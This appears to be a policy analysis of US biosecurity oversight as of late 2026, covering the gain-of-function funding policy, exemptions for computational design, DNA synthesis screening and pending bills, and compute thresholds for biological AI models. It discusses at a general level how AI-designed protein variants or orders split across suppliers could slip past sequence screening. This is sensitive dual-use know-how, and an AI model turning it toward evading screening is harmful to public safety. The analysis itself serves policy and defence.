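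When the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared, it kept the suspension in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up a new review board. The board was due by 18 October 2026, and guidance for institutions by 17 November. Neither appears to have been publicly announced by early December. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own review committees. NIH told its grantees in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that paused projects would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements.

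### What the 2026 research policy prohibits

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The 2024 policy had allowed risky work if officials judged that the benefits justified it. The ban covers research that meets two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing the hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses in agriculture.

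The policy uses the weapons statute's definition of a biological agent and adds toxins. This definition does not rely on a list that could become outdated, so it can cover a newly designed virus if the virus is capable of causing harm. The second part of the test should exclude harmless work that the first part might cover. For example, a bacteriophage modified to kill bacteria faster is arguably a more harmful agent, but it is unlikely to put many people in hospital.

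Designed organisms still fit the wording awkwardly. Most of the seven outcomes describe a change to an existing agent, and a virus written from scratch may have no obvious original to compare it with. A footnote suggests a broad reading, since it counts creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules) as making an agent more harmful, even though that doesn't involve altering an existing microbe either.

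The policy also covers research that only might produce one of the outcomes, which it calls "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Research qualifies if scientists with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Experts can draw on decades of experiments to make that prediction for a modified flu virus, but they may have little to go on for an AI design with no close relatives, which would also make a registration program difficult.

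Scientists have complained about the wording for more familiar organisms too. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy would complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought it could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease.

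### Who decides, and what happens to those who disobey

Under the 2026 policy, the scientist leading the project, called the principal investigator, must first state in writing whether a proposal involves or might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, the investigator and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse the risks and benefits before applying for funding. A designated official then certifies the application.

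The funding agency checks these statements. If it wants to fund a proposal that might be dangerous, it must send the proposal to a single board for the whole government, the Independent Third-Party Review Body. The board should take no more than 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases. It must make sure that the project is not the banned kind of research, and it can recommend changes to the experiments. It then makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

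Review by the new board is more independent than the 2024 arrangement, in which each department reviewed the research it was considering funding. But the funding agencies jointly set up the board, and government officials can sit on it. The White House also has the final say over every agency's plan for carrying out the policy.

Much still depends on the investigator's first answer, because a project that everyone considers harmless never reaches the board. The board may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. An investigator whose work unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

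An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions could also lose current and future funding under the 2024 policy, but it set no such period. Under the new terms, an employer can be held responsible for a researcher's violation. The terms also make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses when someone obtains its money by deception. A university could therefore owe much more than the grant for a false statement about an experiment.

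### Where the money stops

Under the 2026 policy, institutions that take federal life-science money must evaluate all of their life-science research, including privately funded work, and report any potential or actual dangerous gain-of-function research to their main federal funder once a year. But the policy only "strongly encourages" them to develop plans for stopping it. A university could therefore have to report a donor-funded experiment that no federal agency would be allowed to fund, but not have to end it.

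Executive Order 14292 may go further. It requires agencies to make grant recipients certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund any dangerous gain-of-function research". The same sentence goes on to cover other research "in foreign countries", and it is unclear whether that phrase limits the whole certification to work abroad. The 2026 policy leaves the order in force but does not list the certification among its terms for new awards.

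A company with no federal life-science funding does not even have to report. The policy encourages it to adopt equivalent procedures. Under the policy, failing to do so may affect its chances of getting federal grants and contracts later, which matters mainly to start-ups that hope to win federal business. The 2024 policy had the same limit and similar language encouraging these companies to take part voluntarily.

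The first footnote of the 2026 policy acknowledges that grant conditions are not enough to stop dangerous gain-of-function research by all US entities, and that "additional statutory action is required." It leaves privately funded work to an interagency working group, which is to explore possible regulation and legislation. The executive order had asked for a finished strategy on privately funded work by November 2025, along with a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in authority, so the footnote implies that the hardest part of the order had not been done.

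### How well HHS reviewed the research it paid for

GAO audited the older reviews just before the 2026 policy replaced them. Its report, *High Risk Research* (2026, GAO-26-107348), covered the four HHS agencies that fund or carry out pathogen research: NIH, CDC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the preparedness office ASPR. From January 2024 to January 2026, the auditors examined the agencies' procedures and project data, reviewed 11 scientific publications and a few official and policy reports, and interviewed agency officials and eight outside experts.

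The literature did not clearly show whether the research is worth its risks. Seven of the eight experts thought gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Seven agreed it can pose safety and security risks. None of the publications identified an outbreak definitely caused by such work, though one expert was convinced COVID-19 was. The sample was small and seven of the 11 publications were commentaries, so these results are better evidence of how experts disagree than of which side is right.

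GAO found the four agencies' procedures broadly consistent with US biosafety guidance. All four had ways to identify a project's risks, judge the proposed precautions and refuse the work if those were inadequate. At NIH, for instance, outside reviewers flag hazards and staff then go through a checklist. ASPR refuses any proposal that its experts consider gain-of-function research. GAO compared the procedures with standards but did not test whether reviewers had missed a dangerous experiment.

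GAO's main criticism was that the public can't easily check this either. HHS already gives the White House information on the risks its reviews find in dual-use research and the precautions taken, but it publishes little of it. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins covered by the dual-use policies. From 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred only four projects to the department-level review for enhanced pandemic pathogens. Three went ahead after changes, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

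Those two numbers may be consistent, since most work on a listed pathogen does not make it more dangerous. They could also mean that NIH referred too few projects. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS standardize the terms used to decide which proposals are sent for review, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. Without published reasons for the decisions, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

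GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the precautions taken and the number of projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised transparency once the new policy was in place. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in June 2026. The 2026 policy partly meets it, because the new board must report publicly each year on its recommendations. But GAO defined its subject as research that changes the traits of a microorganism, so even if HHS followed the recommendation fully, its reports would reveal little about software that designs microorganisms.

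### How the two policies treat in silico research

Neither the 2024 policy nor its replacement requires approval for ordinary computational research, but they give institutions different instructions about it.

The 2024 policy placed in silico research in a section of voluntary guidance. It encouraged institutions to oversee work that could produce computational models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. Institutions were supposed to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the work should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results responsibly. The guidance applied regardless of who funded the research, and there was no penalty for ignoring it.

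The 2026 policy applies to proposals with "plans to create or modify a biological agent" that came out of in silico (computational) research, if the work would count as dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. But purely computational work "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even if its purpose is to design new kinds of biological agent.

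The policy bars federal funding for life-science research in a country of concern, such as China, or by an entity of concern outside the United States. An entity of concern is, broadly, a foreign institution or individual that the government has named as a security risk. This restriction depends on who takes part, not on what the software can do. A harmless modelling project loses its funding if it has a barred partner, but an American team can use a grant to build a model that designs new pathogens.

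The clause is a limited concession, because the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research already requires work "with a biological agent", which a computer file is not. The larger change is that the policy no longer recommends reviewing the most worrying models. Institutions must still avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy gives them no procedure for deciding whether a design tool counts as such information.

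Instead of such a procedure, the policy commits OSTP to convening an interagency group "to monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* described the group as a new oversight body. That seems to overstate its role, since the policy gives it no deadline, no list of members and no power to stop a project. The group appears to have published nothing so far. The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 brief on AI and biosecurity discussed the in silico clause but did not mention the group.

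### Should computational work be exempt?

The simplest argument for the exemption is that a design cannot infect anyone until someone makes the organism, and the policy applies to that step if federal money pays for it. Most AI designs fail in the laboratory, and the Congressional Research Service cautions that such designs may present no biosecurity risk. Reviewers who had to check every design would spend most of their time on ones that don't work.

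A second argument is that full review is burdensome. It involves a risk-benefit assessment, a mitigation plan and up to 90 days with the board, while a biologist with a design tool can produce hundreds of candidates in a day. The seven outcomes are also very broad when applied to software. For example, a model that predicts how a virus will mutate to escape antibodies could help vaccine designers anticipate those mutations, but it could also help someone design a virus that evades the vaccine.

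The best evidence of overreach comes from laboratory work. About half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. 虎嗅网 also mentions paused antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Officials would probably make similar mistakes if they applied the same wording to computational biology. This is a reason to oppose full review, but a much weaker reason to oppose the 2024 guidance, which concerned only models that directly enabled the design of dangerous agents. Institutions had little chance to show how burdensome the guidance would be, because the order to replace the policy came a day before it was due to take effect.

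The exemption also protects open science. Researchers share code and data to check and improve each other's models, which also help to develop medicines. But protecting this work does not require treating all computational work alike, because an institution could ask about one unusually risky model and leave the rest of its biologists free to publish.

Critics of the exemption can reply that if a biologist can order DNA and laboratory tests from contractors, the hard step in making a weapon may be design. This argument is fairly strong for proteins and toxins, which AI tools can already design. It is weaker for viruses that infect people, because as of September 2026 no published study had shown AI designing a working one from end to end.

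The objection that designs can be copied holds regardless of how good today's tools are. A laboratory can destroy a dangerous sample, but nobody can recall every copy of a published design or open-weight model. Penalties that cut off future funding come too late to help. A funder could prevent the release only through review before publication, and the 2024 guidance at least told institutions to consider the issue at that stage.

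Copying also lets work that began with public money continue with private money. Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to design a toxin unlike any on the select agent list. The team has no plan to make it, so the 2026 policy does not stop the project. A company then downloads the file and makes the toxin for a peaceful purpose. The policy does not cover the company either, because it has no federal funding. If one federally funded team had proposed both steps, the same work might have gone to the review board.

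When introducing a 2025 workshop on this kind of research, the National Academies concluded that policies written for physical laboratory work do not effectively guide the assessment of information from computational studies. Current evidence supports exempting most computational studies from the full review that laboratory experiments receive, but it does not support a blanket exemption from all review, particularly for teams that intend to release a tool built to design toxins or pathogens. A narrow condition on such projects would impose little burden, but it would not bind developers that take no federal research money.

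## Screening of DNA orders

A developer with no federal grant can design a toxin on a computer without any agency's approval, but anyone who wants to use the design must first turn it into DNA, usually by ordering it from a commercial supplier. The supplier receives the design, the buyer's name and a delivery address before making the DNA, and can refuse the order. This makes the order the main point at which existing rules can catch an AI design.

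Outsiders have much less information at other stages. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies, and select agent inspectors have no reason to visit a laboratory that never registers. Screening an order doesn't require knowing which software, if any, wrote the sequence, so the legal duty can stay the same when a new model appears.

Screening DNA orders may also matter more as AI improves. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, summarized early studies of how much AI helps people with real biological work. In these studies, AI did not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory tasks, but it helped a great deal with computational biology. If that pattern holds, more people will reach the ordering stage with designs they could not have produced alone.

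### How a supplier checks an order

Screening begins with software that compares the ordered sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins and flags any match above a set level of similarity. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software checks both the DNA sequence and the protein it would produce, because a resemblance can be clearer in one than in the other.

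A supplier may still fill a flagged order, because vaccine developers and companies that make diagnostic tests need genes from dangerous viruses. The supplier therefore also checks whether the buyer is who they claim to be, whether the institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A gene order that would be routine from a virology institute might be alarming from a private address.

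Screening software is generally cheap, but examining flagged orders takes highly skilled staff and costs more, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. If a supplier's software wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 orders, staff have about 100 harmless orders to examine while the customers wait. The supplier can reduce the number of flagged orders by making the software less sensitive, but the software will then miss more dangerous orders. Competition pushes suppliers towards this cheaper setting, so those that screen most carefully have a commercial reason to want rules that apply to all suppliers.

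### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

Companies began screening before the government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s private developers had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, but coverage was patchy. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the purchase adequately. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) cites this and other episodes as proof that people could get around the safeguards of the time.

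HHS issued its first guidance in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice", and the industry built its own standards on it. The second version, the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), repeated the advice to look for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, but added that screening should eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. According to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, HHS also extended its recommendations to customers and resellers, who should keep records when they pass on a sequence of concern, and to makers of benchtop synthesizers, whose machines should check a sequence before making it.

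Screening was voluntary, and outside checks were rare even among companies that did it. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reported in 2024 that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group that sets voluntary standards, audited its members' screening only when they joined. A member's screening could get worse for years without the consortium finding out.

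In April 2024 OSTP, the White House science office, made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. Recipients could buy DNA and synthesizers only from companies that met the government's terms, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers 6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025) says suppliers had to screen orders, screen customers who ordered sequences of concern, report potentially illegitimate orders, keep records and protect their computer systems. They also had to declare their compliance, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency, so the framework relied largely on suppliers to report accurately on themselves.

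OSTP planned to introduce screening in two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the threshold would fall to 50 from 13 October 2026, and suppliers would also look for harmful sequences outside the regulated lists and for short pieces that a buyer could join into something dangerous. Nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Executive Order 14292 directed OSTP to revise or replace its screening framework.

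### What the 2026 screening policy requires

The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, keeps the basic design of the 2024 framework but relies much less on trust. The table compares the two, drawing mainly on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | 2026 screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Certification, based on a screener that NIST has verified |
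| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Controls on their sale | The machine must also refuse unauthorized jobs |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly |

The duty to buy from certified suppliers falls on recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding. A subrecipient is an organization that gets part of a grant through another, such as a small company working on a university's project. The 2024 framework covered DNA and machines for federally funded projects, but the Congressional Research Service says the new duty applies to "all recipients", who must buy exclusively from certified suppliers. On that reading, the duty would also cover a privately funded experiment at a university that takes federal money, though funding agencies have yet to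 work out such details.

The policy calls a certified company an "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a company must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a verified screener, the software or service that looks for sequences of concern. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Fifty nucleotides can encode about 16 amino acids, compared with about 66 for the old starting threshold of 200. The lower threshold covers many small pieces of genes that suppliers could previously have shipped without screening.

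If an outbreak occurred long after a sale, investigators could use the records to find out who bought a piece of DNA. If screening software later became able to recognize a new kind of threat, a supplier could also recheck the sequences it had kept, although the policy doesn't appear to require this.

Benchtop synthesizers are harder to control because no supplier sees what the owner makes after the sale. Under the new policy, a recipient may buy only machines that run only jobs a verified screener has authorized. The machines can work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified. Without this check inside the laboratory, the select agent rules and the screening of commercial orders might both miss the DNA until somebody had made it.

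The verified screener now reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve with the customer. Direct reporting removes some of the supplier's discretion, which should help when a salesperson is reluctant to offend a good customer. The FBI may also receive many reports about legitimate vaccine research, depending on how NIST defines a flag.

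The penalties resemble those in the July 2026 research policy and include immediate loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and possible liability under the False Claims Act. An institution that falsely certifies its purchases could owe the government far more than the price of the DNA. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so a university's purchasing office has a strong reason to block orders from uncertified suppliers.

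The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, with the last due in October 2027. The new policy is stricter and easier to enforce than the 2024 framework, but replacing that framework delayed the lowering of the threshold to 50 nucleotides by about a year.

### How the work is divided

The White House wrote the policy, which calls for a review at least every four years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and standards, is responsible for most of the technical work. NIST must write the standards for screening and customer verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It must also test screeners and suppliers by red-teaming, which means posing as an adversary to see whether the defences work.

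The agencies that fund life-science research, including HHS and DoD, can withdraw grants from a university that buys synthetic DNA carelessly, but NIST has no such grants to withdraw. The funding agencies must write the purchasing duty into their awards and act on violations. The FBI receives reports of suspicious orders, but ordering a sequence of concern is not a crime in itself. To support a prosecution, the FBI would usually need evidence of a hostile purpose or of unregistered possession of a select agent.

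This arrangement reduces the role of HHS, which defined good screening in 2010 and 2023. NIST, a Commerce Department laboratory, now does that. The change makes sense, since NIST specializes in standards and measurement and had already run a comparison of screening tools. But it separates the people who judge whether a sequence is dangerous from many of the government's disease experts, whose help NIST will need to keep the list current.

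Agencies could also fail to share information with each other. Suppose a screener flags a grant recipient's order and reports it to the FBI. The agency funding the research may know the project well enough to explain the order at once, or may have its own doubts about the laboratory. NIST is responsible for standardizing the timelines and procedures for reports, and those procedures should specify when the FBI consults the funder.

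### Whether screening recognizes AI designs

Screening software is good at recognizing known threats. NIST built a set of test sequences from current screening recommendations and sent it to the developers of screening tools without the answers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool flagged more than 95% of the sequences NIST had labelled as concerning. Every tool also classified more than 97% of all the sequences, harmful and harmless, correctly.

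When the tools disagreed, usually only one differed from the rest. Laird and colleagues traced these cases to differences in the screening algorithms and in the definitions of a sequence of concern. A shared federal list should remove much of the disagreement over definitions. But NIST designed the test to measure the minimum performance a tool ought to achieve. A tool can recognize the known sequences in such a test and still struggle with a protein that someone has thoroughly redesigned.

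Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, tested that harder case in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, and ran them through four screening tools. At first, two screening tools caught most of the variants, another gave mixed results, and one let most of them through. After the developers updated three of the screening tools, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers' software rated most likely to work like the original protein.

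That is a large improvement, and it shows that suppliers can respond to a new kind of design without waiting for a new law. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so the study can't show how many of the 3% of variants still missed would have been harmful. Most AI designs fail in the laboratory, so someone looking for a working one might have to place many orders, and each would give a supplier another chance to notice something odd about the customer.

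All the variants in that study started from known proteins, so the software had something to compare them with. A protein that does the same harm without resembling anything in the database would be a more serious problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has acknowledged that AI might design novel sequences of concern that current tools can't detect. In July, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, with co-authors from several screening developers and two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

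One proposal is to screen DNA orders by predicting what a sequence does, rather than by its similarity to known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this should be feasible for proteins. Of the vast number of possible proteins, physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction to perform a given function, and a model might learn what those proteins have in common. The paper proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and then moving on to the more complex ways pathogens cause disease.

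Toxins are a sensible place to start, since AI can already design them. Progress on viruses will probably be slower, because the data shortage that makes it hard for AI to design a harmful virus would also limit a model's ability to recognize one.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated screening system that also works on benchtop machines. The paper says screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but advances in designing proteins from scratch will gradually make it less effective. That seems about right on present evidence. Screening works well against known threats and, after the recent fixes, against most AI-designed variants of them, but nobody has shown that it works against harmful proteins with no known relative.

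The 2026 policy allows for better methods, because NIST maintains an algorithm as well as a list and can test screeners against new designs. Customer checks also help, since they don't depend on what the sequence looks like. They are most useful if suppliers apply them to every buyer, because a supplier that investigates only customers with flagged orders won't investigate someone whose design the software failed to flag.

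### Private buyers

The most serious objection to the policy is that it doesn't cover buyers without federal life-science funding. According to its text, agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that the policy has no mechanism to enforce this. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone or run separate systems for the two groups. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

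According to one estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, about a quarter of US customers for synthetic DNA receive no federal funding and so are not covered. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives a similar estimate for research on human pathogens, about 25% of which is not federally funded.

Supporters can reasonably reply that most suppliers will screen every order, because they will not want to lose three-quarters of their potential customers, and once they have paid for a verified screener, using it on every order costs little more. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese science newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a prominent advocate of screening, hopes that companies will do this. But a person planning an attack can look for the exceptions, so covering three-quarters of buyers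 doesn't remove three-quarters of the risk.

The funder Sentinel Bio has set itself a more demanding target in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which providers might let an order through. This uncertainty can deter them even while some providers don't screen, but a public list of government-certified suppliers would make it hard to preserve.

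### Old machines, short sequences and NIST's budget

The controls on benchtop synthesizers apply to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that many machines already in laboratories could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require this. The problem will shrink as equipment wears out. But owners who want to avoid screening are the least likely to accept a trade-in, so a voluntary programme will tend to collect machines from people who pose less risk.

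Esvelt objects to the 50-nucleotide threshold because a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers, leaving each with too little of the sequence to recognize it. But a 50-nucleotide threshold is already much stricter than a 200-nucleotide one, and lowering it further would create other problems. Very short sequences are more likely to match a dangerous organism by chance, and laboratories constantly order short pieces of DNA for routine tests. *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* is among the technical work on screening orders that contain short sequences. A lower threshold would not fully answer Esvelt's objection, because suppliers still couldn't see each other's orders. A shared system for comparing orders would address that more directly.

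NIST's funding is a more immediate concern. Its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and does not know whether it will get the funds. Endy still called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. If NIST falls behind, there may be too few verified screeners for suppliers to use, and the purchasing rule will either be delayed or leave researchers with few places to buy DNA.

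A bill to support this work has advanced further than the bills that would make screening mandatory. The House passed H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, in July 2026 (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). The version House Science Committee Democrats (2025) published would authorize $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030 for NIST's research on screening standards. That would help, but Congress wrote the bill before the new policy gave NIST a national certification system to support. The bill also only authorizes the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

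Gronvall also pointed out that the policy applies only within the United States. Foreign suppliers that want American customers may still adopt the US standard, and Hopkins suggests that this economic incentive, rather than diplomacy, could spread screening around the world. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are developing their own measures. Gronvall further noted that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, which is a reason to combine screening with other defences, and argued for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. This limitation matters less for AI designs than for natural pathogens, because a sequence that has never existed in nature usually has to be synthesized at some stage.

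### The open letter

An open letter published on 3 June 2026, and reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for the equipment that makes it. The signers included life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize the letter. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also lists as signers the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

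AI companies give up very little by supporting this mandate. The duties would fall on DNA suppliers, and better screening would reduce the pressure on AI developers to restrict their own models. The manufacturers' signatures are therefore better evidence that the plan is practical, because they would have to carry it out. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in The Scientist by an author from a DNA company, also called for national standards and real consequences for providers that ignore them.

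Established manufacturers would also benefit from a universal screening rule, because they already pay for screening and the rule would impose that cost on rivals that don't. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks. For instance, a rule could require paperwork that only large companies can afford. The best protection is probably to test whether suppliers catch dangerous orders and let them choose their screening method, particularly now that free screening software exists. Manufacturers have a commercial motive for pointing out the gap, but the 2026 policy supports their point, stating that responsible firms have had to compete against those that skip safeguards.

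### The bills that would cover everyone

S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would make screening of DNA orders mandatory. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. The Secretary of Commerce would have to write binding regulations within one year of enactment and review them at least every two years. NIST would develop the technical standards and test screening methods.

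The bill covers anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes and sells synthesis equipment to them, including resellers. It applies whether or not the buyer has a federal grant. Foreign suppliers are covered if they sell to people in the United States, though a US court might struggle to make them pay damages. The bill does not cover American suppliers that sell only to customers abroad, or companies that make DNA solely for their own use.

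Suppliers would have to screen orders against a list of sequences of concern and verify the identity and legitimacy of their customers. The bill also addresses Esvelt's objection about divided orders. Suppliers could send information about possible sequences of concern to a system run by Commerce or an independent organization, without exposing customers' private data. The operator could then detect an order split between companies.

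To limit the burden, Commerce could let suppliers offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. It would also exempt clearly harmless products from customer screening. Random red-team tests and audits would check whether suppliers complied. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status.

The bill would be enforced quite differently from the 2026 policy. The Attorney General could sue a supplier that broke the rules and ask a court to stop the violation or award damages of up to $500,000 from an individual or $750,000 from a company. Those sums might worry a small supplier more than a large one. Because of a clerical error, the bill's enforcement clause refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist. Congress should correct the error before passing the bill, since a similar one in the select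 agent law lasted 14 years.

Teran welcomed the bill but noted analysts' concern that it relies on matching sequences, when AI tools may soon produce functional agents that match nothing on a watchlist. The concern is fair, but the bill would partly address it by requiring NIST to develop guidelines for deciding whether a novel sequence is a sequence of concern, and to research models that predict a sequence's function. Neither task guarantees a working tool, but the regulations could adopt one if it became available.

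The bill would replace earlier federal screening guidelines only if they were voluntary. It would clearly replace the HHS guidance, which is voluntary. The 2026 policy is mandatory for recipients of federal money, so it might remain in force alongside the new regulations, and a supplier would then have to satisfy both. NIST would do the technical work for both, so it could prevent most conflicts by using the same tests and the same list. Section 6 of the bill deals with consolidating biosecurity oversight more broadly.

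H.R. 10197 reached the House on 31 August 2026 and has support there from members of both parties. PolicySoup, a bill-tracking site, lists the bill's purpose in *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". That wording is broad enough to cover private sales and, unlike the definition in S. 3741, suggests an interest in exports. The page doesn't specify which department would write the rules. NTI wants Congress to reconcile the two bills into one that covers sales to American and foreign customers. Under its proposal, Commerce would write the rules and NIST would test the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

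Neither bill appears to have left committee by early December 2026. The Senate sent S. 3741 to its Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee the day it was introduced, and the American Institute of Physics tracker *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) showed no further action by the end of April. H.R. 10197 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. In November, NTI was already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress. Even if the new Congress acted quickly and gave the Commerce Department the same one-year deadline, regulations covering private buyers might not arrive until 2028, after the funding conditions have taken full effect.

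## Rules for AI models and biological data

Screening rules do not require anything of the developer whose software designed the DNA. As of December 2026, no federal rule required developers to test biological design tools for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A 2023 executive order came closest. It directed the Commerce Department to collect safety reports on certain models, but it lasted less than 15 months.

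### The 2023 threshold for biological models

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies developing powerful AI models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the models' weights and how the weights were protected. Companies also had to share the results of red-team tests, including any on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons. The order based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, so they applied whether or not a company received federal funding. Companies didn't need permission to release a model, regardless of its test results.

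Until Commerce could write better criteria, the order determined which models it covered by the computing power used to train them. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", it was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

Even the lower figure would have missed many design tools. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters, multiplied by the number of pieces of data the model reads. For a genome language model, a piece of data is roughly one DNA letter. Suppose a team trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 300 billion letters:

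6 × 7 billion × 300 billion = 1.26 × 10²² operations

The computation used to train the model was about an eighth of the biological threshold and less than a 7,000th of the general one, so the team would not have to report it.

Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models. Melissa Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, reports that it has 40 billion parameters and was trained with 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That amount of training is more than 22 times the biological threshold but only about 2% of the general one. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a few weeks after the order was revoked.

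Further training is another problem for this kind of rule. Someone who downloads Evo 2 and trains it on another billion letters of virus DNA adds about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/400 of the biological threshold. This added training might matter most for safety, because it teaches the model about viruses. The order didn't specify whether the second developer had to include the first developer's computing in the total.

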